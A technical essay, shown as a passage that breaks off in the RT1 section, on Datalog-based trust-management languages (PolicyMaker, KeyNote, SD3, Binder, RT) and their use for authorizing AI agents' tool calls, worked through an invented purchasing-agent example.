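# Datalog-based trust management languages and what they teach about authorizing AI agents

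## Access control as a question of proof

Trust management is an approach to access control in which a computer system grants a request only if it can prove, from its own policy and statements signed by other parties, that the request is permitted. *Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) named the problem and described the first system for it, PolicyMaker. Between 2001 and about 2013, researchers designed policy languages (SD3, Binder, the RT family, SecPAL and DKAL) based on Datalog, a small logic-programming language of facts and if-then rules. In 2025 and 2026, developers of AI agents adopted the same ideas to control what those agents may do.

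A principal is any party that can make statements or requests, such as a person, a service, a cryptographic key, or a software agent. A credential is a statement that a principal has signed with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify its origin and use the statement in their own decisions. A principal delegates when it decides to accept another principal's statements on some matter or to let that principal exercise some rights.

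A conventional system handles a signed request by establishing who signed it, then looking the signer up in a table of rights. In *The Role of Trust Management in Distributed Systems Security*, Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1999) pointed out that reliably identifying the signer doesn't help a recipient who has never dealt with that signer before. They proposed asking instead whether the set *C* of credentials proves that request *r* complies with the local policy *P*. A compliance checker takes *r*, *C* and *P* and returns the answer. The local policy needs no signature because all other authority derives from it, and a credential counts only as far as that policy accepts its issuer. The proof establishes only compliance, so it still succeeds if a trusted issuer signs something false.

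### A tool call and an invoice

The unknown party requesting access is now often a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out. The model only produces text. To send an email or query a database, it emits a tool call, a request that names an outside operation and supplies the arguments, such as a payment operation with an invoice number and an amount. A program outside the model must permit or refuse the call. Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor if it checks every security-relevant action before the action takes effect. The check belongs outside the model because the model's output depends on everything it has read, including text that outsiders wrote, so its claims about its own rights are not proof.

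The following example is an invented illustration and comes from none of the works cited here. A company uses software agents for purchasing, under these rules:

- The finance office names the purchasing agents.
- The payment service pays an invoice under 5,000 on a purchasing agent's request if the invoice's owner approved it.
- The lead agent may appoint helpers, who may not appoint others.

The owner of an invoice is the employee responsible for it, and a helper may request payments on the same terms as the other purchasing agents. Suppose the lead agent appointed a helper this morning, and the helper now requests payment of an invoice for 3,200. The payment service has no record of this helper, but it can still decide whether to allow the payment if it has the finance office's statement about the lead agent, the lead agent's statement about the helper and the owner's approval.

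### Lists and certificates

An access control list records which principal has which rights over an object. It works well inside one machine with a known set of users, but is harder to manage elsewhere. *Distributed Trust* (Ioannidis and Keromytis, 2004) calculates that a system with *N* users, *M* objects and *X* variables that bear on a decision may need *N* × *M* rules of size *X*, all of which someone must maintain and distribute securely. A thousand users and ten thousand objects can require up to ten million rules. Delegation is also awkward. Someone with the right to edit the payment service's list has to add the new helper, so the lead agent must either receive that right or wait for an administrator. A plain list also has no place for a condition such as "if the owner approved", so a programmer has to build the condition into the application and rebuild the application when the policy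 changes.

X.509, the standard behind most certificates on the internet, solves a narrower problem. An X.509 certificate binds a name to a public key and is signed by a certifying authority, which may itself hold a certificate from a higher authority. The application must decide what the holder of the name may do, so it needs its own table mapping names to actions. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy considered that table as much of a security risk as the binding of keys to names. The binding can also be wrong, and Ioannidis and Keromytis recall that Verisign once issued a certificate in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to an unknown person. DeTreville observed in *Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language* (2002) that an X.509 certificate, put into English, has no verb, because it lists values without indicating how they are related.

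SPKI and SDSI, two 1990s proposals whose designers later combined them, came closer. SDSI let each principal define local names and groups of principals. SPKI attached permissions directly to keys, in a certificate with five fields: the issuer, the subject, the authorization, the validity dates, and a yes-or-no flag for whether the subject may pass the authorization on. That flag is too coarse for the purchasing example. The lead agent needs a "yes" to appoint helpers, but it can then give a helper a "yes" too.

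DeTreville found other gaps. In SPKI, an authority can grant only rights it holds itself, so a motor vehicle department that licenses drivers would have to be a licensed driver. The finance office would likewise need the power to request payments in order to name the people who may request them. Both systems could require approval from *k* of *n* principals, but had no easy way to require one approval from each of two groups, such as the Democrats and the Republicans in the U.S. Senate.

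### Policies written as programs

PolicyMaker put almost no limits on what a policy could express. Each policy or credential, called an assertion, had a source, one or more keys that it authorized, and a filter. The filter was a program that read a description of the requested action and accepted or rejected it. Users could write filters as regular expressions or in a restricted version of the text-processing language AWK, and the design allowed other languages. For example, an assertion could easily authorize a key to sign purchase orders up to $500 alone and up to $5,000 with a countersignature from another authorized key, without mentioning the signers' names or ranks.

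Delegation worked through chains. In one of the designers' examples, the local policy accepts Bob's key for any email that names Bob Labs as its organization. Bob signs a credential that accepts Alice's key for email from "Alice". A message that Alice signs as Alice of Bob Labs passes the filters in both the policy and the credential. The policy's filter rejects the message if she claims to belong to Matt Labs, and Bob's filter rejects it if she signs as John. A filter could also inspect the chain, so an issuer could limit how far others passed on its authority. PolicyMaker could therefore have enforced the rule that helpers may not appoint anyone.

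*Compliance Checking in the PolicyMaker Trust Management System*, by Blaze, Feigenbaum and Strauss, shows how this freedom complicates what the checker must compute. It models the process as a shared blackboard. Each assertion reads the approvals already there and may add its own, including conditional ones. If two officers each approve an expense only on condition that the other does, simple yes-or-no answers would leave both waiting forever. On the blackboard, each can post "I approve if the other approves", read the other's note, and then approve. A request complies if some finite sequence of assertion runs, with repeats allowed, puts the policy's own approval of the request on the blackboard.

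In general, no algorithm can answer this question, because a checker cannot even tell whether an arbitrary program will halt. Limits on running time make the problem decidable but leave it NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. It stays NP-hard even when every assertion is monotonic, meaning that extra evidence never makes it withdraw an approval. In the proof of this last result, one assertion keeps adding records to the blackboard. The policy assertion's time allowance grows with the length of its input, so it gains enough time to solve a hard puzzle by brute force.

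Blaze, Feigenbaum and Strauss found a tractable case, which the working system used. Assertions must be monotonic, must not post approvals in another's name, and must stay within limits on running time and output. With *n* assertions that can each approve at most *m* different actions, the blackboard can hold at most *mn* approvals. The checker runs all the assertions *mn* times and never erases anything. Once a pass adds no approvals, later passes won't add any either, so *mn* passes are enough.

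This made it possible to decide single requests, but it did not help with policy analysis, which concerns what a policy could permit under some or all future conditions. A company might want to know whether any combination of credentials would ever let a helper have an invoice over 5,000 paid. When filters are written in a general programming language, answering that question means predicting how arbitrary programs behave on infinitely many possible inputs, which no algorithm can do in general. Time limits on each run do not help, because there are still infinitely many inputs. An administrator can test a PolicyMaker policy on any number of requests and still not know what it permits.

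*The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1999) gave up some of this generality. KeyNote has one fixed assertion language, without loops or recursion, so that the computation needed to evaluate an assertion stays proportional to its size. A "Licensees" field lists the keys that receive authority and can combine them with "and", "or" and thresholds. It can require, for example, the chief executive, or all three vice-presidents, or any five of ten board members. A "Conditions" field tests attributes of the request, such as a file name or an amount. The prototype searches for a path of satisfied assertions from the local policy to the key that made the request. KeyNote only returns an answer. The application has to enforce that answer and can ignore it, and the same is true of any policy engine that sits beside an AI agent.

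KeyNote could test the 5,000 limit, since its conditions include numerical comparison, but the owner's approval is harder to express. DeTreville's test case was a rule that employees may read a file if their boss approves. He judged it difficult to encode in PolicyMaker or KeyNote because both express conditions on the request, and neither lets an author define a separate relation such as "boss" and use it in other rules. The key that must approve depends on who is asking, just as it depends on the invoice in the purchasing example. His criticism fits KeyNote better than the blackboard version of PolicyMaker, where assertions could presumably have shared intermediate facts, though only through private conventions that the engine did not interpret.

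Dropping loops did not make KeyNote policies analyzable either. Soutei's *Authorization and Role-Based Access control. Survey and notes*, written in 2004 for another authorization project, cites a proof by Ninghui Li and John Mitchell that no algorithm can tell in general whether even a single KeyNote assertion authorizes any request. The same notes show that a small convenience in KeyNote, turning text that is not a valid number into zero, can open a security hole. An example in KeyNote's specification grants full access to user number zero, so a user number mistyped as "65535-" would receive full access.

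### Datalog

Datalog offered a way to define new relations without allowing arbitrary programs. A Datalog program consists of facts and rules. A fact applies a predicate to constants. For example, `boss(ana, ben)` applies the predicate `boss` and means that Ana is Ben's boss. A rule has the form `head :- body`, and the head holds if everything in the body holds. Words that start with a capital letter are variables, which stand for any constant, and a comma means "and". Several rules with the same head predicate give alternative ways to establish it. Every variable in the head must also occur in the body. The program below extends DeTreville's case from the direct boss to any superior, and lets employees read a ledger with a superior's approval.

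```
boss(ana, ben).
boss(ben, carla).
boss(carla, dina).
employee(dina).
approves(ana, dina).

above(X, Y) :- boss(X, Y).
above(X, Z) :- boss(X, Y), above(Y, Z).
can_read(X) :- employee(X), above(Y, X), approves(Y, X).
```

The second rule for `above` is recursive because its body contains the predicate it helps define. It covers a management chain of any length, whereas a list of cases would only cover chains up to a fixed length. Delegation has the same structure, since a chain of appointments also repeats a single relation.

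Bottom-up evaluation starts with the facts and repeatedly applies every rule to everything known so far until a round yields nothing new. The set of statements has then reached a fixed point.

| Round | New statements | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `above(ana, ben)`, `above(ben, carla)`, `above(carla, dina)` | the three `boss` facts |
| 2 | `above(ana, carla)`, `above(ben, dina)` | a `boss` fact and a result of round 1 |
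| 3 | `above(ana, dina)` | `boss(ana, ben)` and `above(ben, dina)` |
| 4 | `can_read(dina)` | `employee(dina)`, `above(ana, dina)`, `approves(ana, dina)` |
| 5 | none | fixed point |

The steps that derive `can_read(dina)` prove that Dina may read the ledger. An evaluator can work bottom-up from the facts, or top-down from the request to the facts that would support it, and get the same answers. The PolicyMaker checker also works bottom-up as it makes passes over its blackboard, but in Datalog the steps are simple rules that a person or another program can inspect.

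Under the **closed-world assumption**, Datalog treats any statement it cannot derive as false. No rule derives `can_read(ben)`, so Ben may not read the ledger, even without a rule forbidding it. Access is therefore denied by default. However, Datalog does not distinguish a false statement from one that nobody has supplied. Ben may well be an employee even though the program lacks `employee(ben)`.

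Datalog evaluation always terminates because the language has no function symbols, so rules cannot build new values out of old ones. Prolog, the larger language Datalog comes from, does have them, and a Prolog rule that derives the successor of every number already derived runs forever. A Datalog program can only derive statements about the constants it began with. The program above has four constants, three predicates with two arguments and two with one, which allows 3 × 16 + 2 × 4 = 56 possible statements. Every round of evaluation except the last adds at least one of them, so evaluation must stop.

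For a fixed set of rules, Datalog evaluation takes at most polynomial time in the number of facts. The recursive rule for `above` has three variables, so with *c* constants there are at most *c*³ ways to fill it in during each round, and the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of possible statements. Doubling the constants multiplies the worst case for that rule in one round by eight, whereas an exponential method would square it or do worse. The guarantee depends on the rules staying fixed, because the exponent rises with the number of variables in a rule and the number of arguments in a predicate, so it weakens when strangers can submit rules as well as facts.

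Plain Datalog is monotonic, meaning that adding a fact or a rule to a program can create new conclusions but can never withdraw an old one. PolicyMaker and KeyNote have the same property, and the KeyNote specification gives the practical reason for it: a network failure that loses a credential can never cause the system to authorize a dangerous action. A client also gains nothing by withholding evidence. The drawback is that no added statement can take a right away, so a revocation list has no direct equivalent. In their 1999 survey, Blaze and colleagues proposed that the requester instead present a fresh certificate that its credential has not been revoked. This turns a negative condition into a positive one but requires issuing all those certificates.

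Many policies are easier to write with "not", as in `can_read(X) :- employee(X), not suspended(X)`, but unrestricted negation can make a program ambiguous. If another rule suspends every employee who cannot read the ledger, then "Dina can read and is not suspended" and "Dina cannot read and is suspended" are both consistent with the rules, which give no basis for choosing between them. Stratified negation prevents this by sorting predicates into layers and letting a rule negate only predicates from lower layers. The evaluator computes each layer to its fixed point before starting the next, and it rejects programs that cannot be layered this way, including this pair of rules. Evaluation still terminates in polynomial time, but it is no longer monotonic, because adding the fact `suspended(dina)` withdraws `can_read(dina)`. In a network, a suspension notice may be missing only because it is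 late, so the evaluator may grant access that it should deny.

Plain Datalog still lacks two features that the payment service needs. The first is constraints, which are conditions on values, such as a limit on an amount. If fractions count, infinitely many amounts are under 5,000, so no finite list of facts can define "under 5,000". The second is a way to record who made a statement. The payment service must distinguish an approval that the owner signed from one that the helper made up, but `approves(ana, dina)` does not include its source. Binder adds the source with an operator called `says`.

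## SD3 and Binder, 2001 to 2002

PolicyMaker and KeyNote decide a request using the credentials they receive, which the application has to find first. In *Policy-Directed Certificate Retrieval*, Gunter and Jim (1998) expected large systems to need automated help moving certificates around the network. For efficiency, they wanted that help close to the policy verifier, the program that uses the certificates, and they built a prototype policy language called QCM to test the idea. In *SD3*, Jim (2001) combined retrieval with a Datalog-based policy language, Secure Dynamically Distributed Datalog (SD3), and added certified evaluation, a way to catch the engine's own mistakes.

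### Fetching missing credentials

*The 2001 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* (Zurko, 2001) summarizes Jim's talk on SD3. An application sends a query to an SD3 engine, which answers if it has the certificates it needs. Otherwise, it queries another engine that might hold the missing certificates, and that engine may query others. In the purchasing example, a payment service built on SD3 could fetch the finance office's statement about the lead agent, so the helper would not have to supply it.

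Jim demonstrated SD3 with a secure version of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates host names into network addresses. No single server holds all the names. The root server delegates parts of the name space to other servers, which can delegate smaller parts, and a program called a resolver follows these delegations to find an address. The original protocol gives the resolver no evidence that an answer is genuine. Jim assumed that name servers have records of addresses, keys and delegations, and he wrote the resolver as a policy that defines when host name *n* has address *a*. It has five cases:

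- The resolver already has an address record for the name.
- The resolver has looked up the key and address of one name server and securely follows its delegation to the next one down.
- An address record counts only if the right key signed it.
- The resolver repeats the search recursively further down the tree.
- The name is nowhere below the current server, so the search starts again from the root.

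The recursive case works like the rule for `above` in the ledger program, with delegations between servers in place of bosses.

Audience members compared this policy with BIND, a widely used and far longer DNS server program. Jim said his code did approximately what BIND should do, but his prototype only ran a simulation, and its message format differed from the real one. BIND also handled updates and revocation, and Zurko noted in a summary that DNS needs revocation to scale.

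### Certified evaluation

Fetching certificates made SD3 more complicated than a system like SPKI, and Jim recognized that it might become too complicated to trust. SD3's engine checks signatures, optimizes queries, caches results, exchanges messages with other engines and evaluates rules. A bug in any of these parts could grant a request that the policy forbids, even if the policy is correct and easy to read.

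Jim solved this by making the evaluator output a proof with each answer. A separate checker releases an answer only after verifying that it follows from the policy. The proofs are long, but each step is simple, so checking a proof takes less work than finding it.

The ledger program from the previous section illustrates the difference. A proof that Dina may read the ledger takes four steps:

| Step | Conclusion | Premises |
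|---|---|---|
| 1 | `above(carla, dina)` | `boss(carla, dina)` |
| 2 | `above(ben, dina)` | `boss(ben, carla)` and step 1 |
| 3 | `above(ana, dina)` | `boss(ana, ben)` and step 2 |
| 4 | `can_read(dina)` | `employee(dina)`, step 3 and `approves(ana, dina)` |

For each step of the proof, a checker puts the constants into the relevant rule and confirms that every premise is a given fact or the conclusion of an earlier step. The checker does not need to search for a proof. The bottom-up evaluator derived seven statements to reach the same result, but the proof needs only four of them.

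Certified evaluation removes the optimizer, the cache, the core evaluator and the retrieval code from the trusted computing base, the code whose errors can break security. According to Zurko's summary, the remaining base is about as small as SPKI's. The checker must still be correct, and so must the code that verifies signatures, because a valid proof can start from a forged certificate. The policy also remains trusted, because the checker cannot detect when an administrator has written the wrong rule.

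The checker protects only against wrongly granted requests. If the evaluator misses a valid derivation, or attaches a faulty proof to a correct answer, a legitimate request fails. An audience member asked whether the proofs and the checker would grow disproportionately if SD3 had to support all of BIND's irregularities. Jim said he believed it would scale, though a simulated prototype is weak evidence for that.

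### Proofs supplied by the client

Once checking a proof is separate from searching for one, the search can happen on another machine. DeTreville's Binder lets a service require each client to build the proof and send it with the request. This moves work from a busy service to its less busy clients and makes it harder to overload the service with requests that take a lot of computation to evaluate. The client needs the policy to build the proof, and the service can send the policy because it consists of statements that fit into certificates.

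Monotonicity makes this division of labor safe. A client that knows only a few relevant statements can still build a valid proof, and no other statement the service knows can invalidate it. A proof does fail if one of its statements has expired when the proof arrives, but the service can then tell the client which one and ask for a new proof.

Andrew Appel and Edward Felten had already proposed a system in which clients supply proofs in a higher-order logic more expressive than Datalog. No algorithm can decide in general whether a proof exists in that logic. This does not affect a server that only checks proofs, but each client needs a way to find them. DeTreville thought it impractical to put a large amount of handwritten proof-finding code at every site that makes requests. A Binder client can use an ordinary Datalog evaluator instead.

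### Contexts and the `says` operator

A Binder context is one participant's Datalog program together with that participant's pair of cryptographic keys. The private key signs the statements that leave the context, and the public key also serves as the context's name, so contexts need no central registry of names. An organization can export a fact, a rule or a conclusion that its program has derived. The recipient imports the statement with a prefix that identifies the signer:

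```
rsa:3:c1ebab5d says employee(john_smith, bigco).
```

The string before `says` is a shortened public key, in this case that of the human resources office at a fictional company named BigCo. The statement records that BigCo HR counts John Smith as an employee. It does not make him an employee as far as the recipient's own program is concerned. For that, the recipient needs a rule that accepts HR's word:

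```
employee(X, bigco) :- rsa:3:c1ebab5d says employee(X, bigco).
```

Without such a rule, neither the imported statement nor anything else HR signs has any effect. A stranger can send a service any number of certificates, but the service will derive no permission from them unless its own rules lead to that stranger's key.

Long keys make programs hard to read, so Binder programmers can define local names. The fact `bound(bigco_hr, rsa:3:c1ebab5d)` ties a name to the key, and a rule can accept statements from any `K` for which `bound(bigco_hr, K)` holds. The examples below write `bigco_hr` for the key. Constants such as `john_smith` pass from one context to another unchanged, so the same constant may refer to two people if two companies each employ a John Smith. If that matters, the programmer can add an argument with the key of the context where the name belongs.

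### How Binder imports statements

DeTreville added two proof rules to Datalog. The first covers atoms, which are single statements such as `member(john_smith, bcl)`. If context *C* signs an atom that has no `says` prefix, any other context can import it with the prefix `C says`. Contexts cannot import an atom that already has a prefix.

To see why, suppose *C* tells *D* that John is a member, and *D* signs `C says member(john_smith, bcl)` and sends it to a service. If the service accepted this statement unchanged, *D* could invent statements by *C*. Replacing *C* with *D* would attribute the claim to *D*, who only reported what *C* said. The accurate version would be `D says C says member(john_smith, bcl)`, but Binder does not allow two prefixes. *D* must instead forward the original certificate with *C*'s signature, which the service can verify.

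The second proof rule covers Datalog rules, and it treats a fact as a rule with an empty body. It has three steps:

1. Reject the certificate if the head of the rule already has a prefix.
2. Put `C says` in front of the head, where *C* is the signer.
3. Put `C says` in front of every atom in the body that has no prefix, and leave the others alone.

Suppose *C* signs `member(X, bigco) :- member(X, bcl)`. The recipient imports it as:

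```
C says member(X, bigco) :- C says member(X, bcl).
```

Step 3 preserves the rule's meaning. Without the added prefix in the body, the recipient would look for members of `bcl` among its own conclusions and could attribute to *C* a membership that *C* would never have accepted. If the body already names a source, as in `D says member(X, bcl)`, that prefix stays unchanged. Step 1 prevents *C* from signing a rule that attributes a statement to another context. It also prevents a recipient from exporting an imported rule again, because the rule's head now has a prefix, so the recipient has to pass on the original certificate instead.

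### Translation into plain Datalog

Because each atom in Binder has at most one prefix, Binder translates directly into Datalog. The prefix becomes an extra first argument, so `C says member(X, bcl)` becomes `member(C, X, bcl)`. A local atom, which has no prefix, gets `null` as its first argument, a constant that appears nowhere else. An ordinary Datalog evaluator can then run the program in polynomial time. This bound applies to a decision based on the statements currently in the context and doesn't account for any that may arrive later.

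Unlimited quotation would break this translation. Two contexts that kept importing and re-exporting each other's statements could produce `a says b says a says ...` at any length. Repeated quotation would thus act like the function symbols that Datalog leaves out, and the number of possible statements would no longer be finite. DeTreville considered allowing any number of prefixes on atoms, and prefixes on the terms inside them, and concluded that such a language would soon become undecidable. A limit of two prefixes should be harmless, since it would only require one more argument. DeTreville suspected that some looser versions of Binder would keep the polynomial bound, but also that the restrictions would matter little in practice.

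### Two routes to the same conclusion

DeTreville's main example has three contexts: BigCo HR, BCL HR, and service S. BigCo owns a laboratory, BigCo Labs (BCL), which has its own HR office. BigCo HR accepts BCL HR's statements about who works at BCL and counts all BCL employees as BigCo employees. Service S accepts BigCo HR's statements about who works at BigCo. BCL HR knows that John Smith works there, and S needs to derive that he is a BigCo employee.

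In the first route, conclusions travel. BCL HR signs `employee(john_smith, bcl)` and sends it to BigCo HR, whose program contains these rules:

```
employee(X, bcl)   :- bcl_hr says employee(X, bcl).
employee(X, bigco) :- employee(X, bcl).
```

BigCo HR derives `employee(john_smith, bigco)`, signs it and sends it to service S. S imports it with the prefix `bigco_hr says` and applies its own rule, which accepts HR's statement.

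In the second route, rules travel. BCL HR sends its certificate about John Smith straight to S, and BigCo HR sends S its two rules in signed certificates. After import, S has the following program, in which only the last line is its own:

```
bcl_hr says employee(john_smith, bcl).
bigco_hr says employee(X, bcl)   :- bcl_hr says employee(X, bcl).
bigco_hr says employee(X, bigco) :- bigco_hr says employee(X, bcl).
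employee(X, bigco) :- bigco_hr says employee(X, bigco).
```

The second line derives that BigCo HR counts John Smith as a BCL employee, the third that it counts him as a BigCo employee, and the fourth that S does too. In plain Datalog, the same program reads:

```
employee(bcl_hr, john_smith, bcl).
employee(bigco_hr, X, bcl)   :- employee(bcl_hr, X, bcl).
employee(bigco_hr, X, bigco) :- employee(bigco_hr, X, bcl).
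employee(null, X, bigco)     :- employee(bigco_hr, X, bigco).
```

Evaluation reaches its fixed point with four statements.

In the first route, BigCo HR must process and sign a statement for every laboratory employee, but these statements don't reveal to S how the company is organized. In the second, BigCo HR signs two rules once and can then go offline, while S does the reasoning, and the rules reveal which office BigCo relies on.

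In the second route, service S derives `bigco_hr says employee(john_smith, bigco)` although BigCo HR never signed that statement and may never have heard of John Smith. In Binder, `says` covers both the statements a principal signed directly and whatever follows from the rules it signed, so an auditor who wants to know what HR signed needs the certificates themselves.

### Delegation without a special construct

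Binder has no built-in command for delegation. It uses the same rule, the last line of S's program, to express that S trusts BigCo HR, that S delegates the identification of employees to HR, or that HR speaks for S on this matter.

Because delegation is an ordinary rule, whoever writes it can add conditions. A service can accept HR's statements only about full-time employees, or only if the payroll office also confirms the person. Rules also cover two cases that SPKI handled badly. One rule can require endorsements from one Democratic and one Republican senator, and another, `licensed(X) :- dmv says licensed(X)`, lets the motor vehicle department license drivers without being licensed itself.

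The grammar requires a constant in the predicate position, so no single rule can accept everything that HR says. A service that relies on HR for employment, job titles and office locations needs at least three nearly identical rules.

Unlike Binder, the earlier Datalog-based language Delegation Logic, by Ninghui Li, Benjamin Grosof and Joan Feigenbaum, had built-in constructs for delegation. DeTreville objected that policy writers could not define their own variants of delegation in it or pass such rules in certificates.

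### Certificates with facts and certificates with rules

According to DeTreville, SD3 certificates can contain only facts. An SD3 engine can query BigCo HR for a list of employees, but HR cannot send a signed rule for S to apply on its own. SD3 therefore supports the first route in the BigCo example but not the second. SD3 engines can partly compensate for this limit by querying each other while they evaluate a request, provided the other engine is online.

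Binder's signed rules let a principal publish its policy once and have others apply it. They also weaken the guarantee on running time, which holds only for a fixed set of rules. In SD3, the administrator writes the local rules and outsiders can only add data, but in Binder an outsider can submit a rule with 20 variables. In a context with 100 constants, there are 100²⁰ ways to fill those variables, and a naive evaluator might try a large share of them before finding the conclusion useless. A service could limit the size of the rules it imports or refuse rules from strangers.

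### The purchasing example in Binder

The payment service from the previous section could use this policy:

```
lead(L)  :- finance says lead(L).
agent(A) :- finance says agent(A).
agent(H) :- lead(L), L says helper(H).
can(A, pay, I) :- agent(A), small(I), owner(I, O), O says approved(I).
```

The first two rules accept the finance office's statements about who is the lead agent and who is a purchasing agent. The third makes a principal a purchasing agent if the lead agent has appointed it as a helper. The last rule permits payment of invoice `I` if it is small and its owner approved it. The variable `O` appears before `says`, so the key required for approval depends on the invoice. Such conditions were difficult to encode in KeyNote.

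The helper's request for 3,200 concerns invoice `inv_88`, which belongs to an employee named Dora. The service imports three certificates and looks up two facts in its own records:

```
finance says lead(lead_1).
lead_1 says helper(helper_7).
dora says approved(inv_88).
small(inv_88).
owner(inv_88, dora).
```

It derives `lead(lead_1)`, then `agent(helper_7)`, and finally `can(helper_7, pay, inv_88)`. The proof has one branch for the appointment and one for the approval, and the last rule joins them. DeTreville listed this kind of branching as one of Binder's advantages over PolicyMaker and KeyNote, whose proofs he described as linear chains.

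Binder fits other parts of the company's rules less well. It cannot compare numbers, so "under 5,000" becomes the predicate `small`, and another program has to determine which invoices qualify. If the company raises the limit to 6,000, the policy will cover more invoices even though its text has not changed. Binder also cannot express actions or state, so the permission remains derivable after the invoice is paid, and the application has to prevent a second payment.

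The ban on further appointment causes the most trouble because Binder has no negation with which to state it. The ban holds only as long as no rule lets a helper appoint another. Under the current policy, if `helper_7` signs `helper(helper_8)`, the service imports the statement, but the third rule does not apply because `helper_7` is not a lead agent. If an administrator later adds `lead(H) :- agent(H)` for some other purpose, that removes the ban without warning.

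The lead agent can also remove it without touching the policy. It only has to sign this rule:

```
helper(X) :- helper_7 says helper(X).
```

The payment service imports the rule as `lead_1 says helper(X) :- helper_7 says helper(X)`. When `helper_7` appoints `helper_8`, the service derives `lead_1 says helper(helper_8)` and accepts the new agent. The service's policy cannot treat this differently from an appointment that the lead agent signed itself, because Binder uses `says` for both. A principal trusted on some matter can therefore delegate that authority by signing a rule, and the service's own rules cannot prevent it.

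If certificates carried only facts, as in SD3, the lead agent could still sign every name the helper suggested. No policy language can prevent that, but the lead agent would have to sign each appointment with its key, and the company could see when it did. A Binder service can achieve the same effect by refusing rules from the lead agent, but Binder's grammar cannot express the refusal, so the import software would have to handle it. Delegation Logic lets a policy state how many further times a principal may pass authority on (Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum 2003), and SecPAL later offered a control over delegation depth.

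### Too weak or too strong

DeTreville's experience with Binder came mostly from small programs. He used them to compare security languages and sample policies, translated many examples by hand, and built prototypes of automatic translators from other languages into Binder. Binder programs also ran in an existing Prolog system after translation. He left out some planned features because none of these examples needed them. That is reasonable for a first design, but it does not show that a large organization could do without them.

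DeTreville was unsure whether Binder would prove too weak or too strong. It might be too weak because it lacks actions and state, and because programmers must write out every trust relation, which could make large programs wordy. One remedy for the wordiness was to add proof rules for concepts such as "speaks for". Binder also needed an extension for revocation, such as short-lived statements, freshness requirements or references to shared state.

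DeTreville also worried that policy authors could easily misuse Binder's powerful constructs and write complex policies that were wrong. A simpler language might be easier to use and still express enough. The purchasing example supports this concern. Its four rules appear to confine appointments to the lead agent, but one signed rule from outside defeats them.

As a compromise, DeTreville suggested using Binder to define families of predicates for particular applications. Non-specialists would write policies with these limited predicates, and policies from different families could still work together because the predicates would all be defined in Binder. He had not tested the idea. Andrew Pimlott and Oleg Kiselyov later built a Binder dialect, Soutei, for practical use and found that large distributed policies required substantial changes to the language, according to the abstract in flyingpenguin's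 *Replacing Access Controls for Large Sets*.

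## The RT family of role-based languages, 2001 to 2003

DeTreville's compromise for Binder was to give non-specialists a small set of ready-made predicates. Li, Winsborough and Mitchell had already built a stricter form of that idea into RT0, a language they introduced in *Distributed Credential Chain Discovery in Trust Management* (2001). Every RT0 credential has one of four fixed forms. RT stands for role-based trust management, and RT1, RTT and RTD extend RT0.

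All four forms state who belongs to a role, which is a named set of principals. Principal A defines the role `A.r`, read "A's r role", and only A can sign credentials that add members to it. A role can represent a group, a job, an attribute such as being a student, or a permission. For example, the members of `OS.shutdown` are the principals that may shut down a computer. A service grants a request if it can prove that the requester belongs to the role that governs the request.

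In *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework* (2002), Li, Mitchell and Winsborough explained the choice with the example of a bookstore that gives students of a nearby university a 15% discount. The store should be able to state this policy once, and a student should only have to show an ordinary student ID. KeyNote and SPKI credentials pass permissions from key to key, so the university would have to sign a discount credential for every student and every shop, or keep a separate key pair for the group of students. Delegation Logic could express the policy, but its certificates, like those of SD3, contain only an issuer and a statement. The student is one of several arguments in the statement, and nothing marks that argument as the certificate's subject. An RT credential always identifies its subject, so a search for credentials can start from the requester as well as from the service.

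### Four forms of credential

In the table below, capital letters in the left column stand for principals. They appear in lower case in the Datalog column because Datalog reserves capitals for variables.

| Credential | Meaning as sets | Datalog |
|---|---|---|
| `A.r ← D` | D is a member of A.r | `member(a, r, d).` |
| `A.r ← B.s` | A.r contains every member of B.s | `member(a, r, X) :- member(b, s, X).` |
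| `A.r ← A.s.t` | A.r contains every member of Y.t, for every Y in A.s | `member(a, r, X) :- member(a, s, Y), member(Y, t, X).` |
| `A.r ← B.s ∩ C.t` | A.r contains every principal that is in both B.s and C.t | `member(a, r, X) :- member(b, s, X), member(c, t, X).` |

If several credentials define the same role, the role contains the members from all of them. An intersection can include more than two roles.

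The third form uses a linked role, `A.s.t`. Li and Mitchell's *RT* (2003) describes a shared calendar program whose users can admit "my family members' friends". In RT0, that is `Me.friends ← Me.family.friends`. The user lists the family members, and each of them decides who their own friends are. SDSI already allowed linked names of any length, while RT0 allows only two role names in a link. This limit doesn't reduce expressive power, because a policy author can split a longer link with an intermediate role. Li and colleagues also hoped that having to name the intermediate role would make policy authors think about what it meant.

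In Binder's terms, `member(a, r, X)` corresponds to `A says r(X)`. Each RT0 credential becomes a Datalog rule without negation, so new credentials can only add members. The fixed forms also remove a weakness of Binder, where an outsider could send a service a rule with 20 variables. The rules in the table have at most two variables, so with 100 constants there are at most 10,000 ways to fill in each rule, whoever signed the credential.

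### A chain of four credentials

In Li and Mitchell's example, a fictional company called EOrg treats university students as preferred customers. EOrg relies on an accrediting board, ABU, to identify universities rather than keeping its own list.

```
(1) EOrg.preferred  ← EOrg.university.student
(2) EOrg.university ← ABU.accredited
(3) ABU.accredited  ← StateU
(4) StateU.student  ← Alice
```

Bottom-up evaluation reaches its fixed point in four rounds:

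| Round | New members | Credentials used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | StateU in `ABU.accredited`, Alice in `StateU.student` | (3), (4) |
| 2 | StateU in `EOrg.university` | (2) |
| 3 | Alice in `EOrg.preferred` | (1) |
| 4 | none | fixed point |

EOrg has accepted a student card from StateU, a university it may never have heard of. It treats StateU as an authority on students because ABU certified that StateU has a particular attribute. KeyNote cannot express this kind of delegation, because each KeyNote assertion must list the keys that receive authority.

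### Roles with parameters

Li and colleagues built the calendar and a web-based file store on RT0. Policies in both programs often needed features that RT0 lacked, and an ad hoc layer on top of the language had to supply them. This experience led to the extensions.

RT1 adds parameters to role names. A company called Alpha can let managers evaluate the people they manage with one credential, where RT0 would need one for every employee:

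```
Alpha.evaluatorOf(?Y) ← Alpha.managerOf(?Y)
```

A variable starts with a question mark, and its author can limit its values. `StateU.diploma(?, ?Year:[1955..1958])` covers everyone who received any degree from StateU in those four years. The keyword `this` refers to the principal whose membership is in question. Alpha uses it to give a pay raise to anyone whose evaluator reports a good performance:

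```
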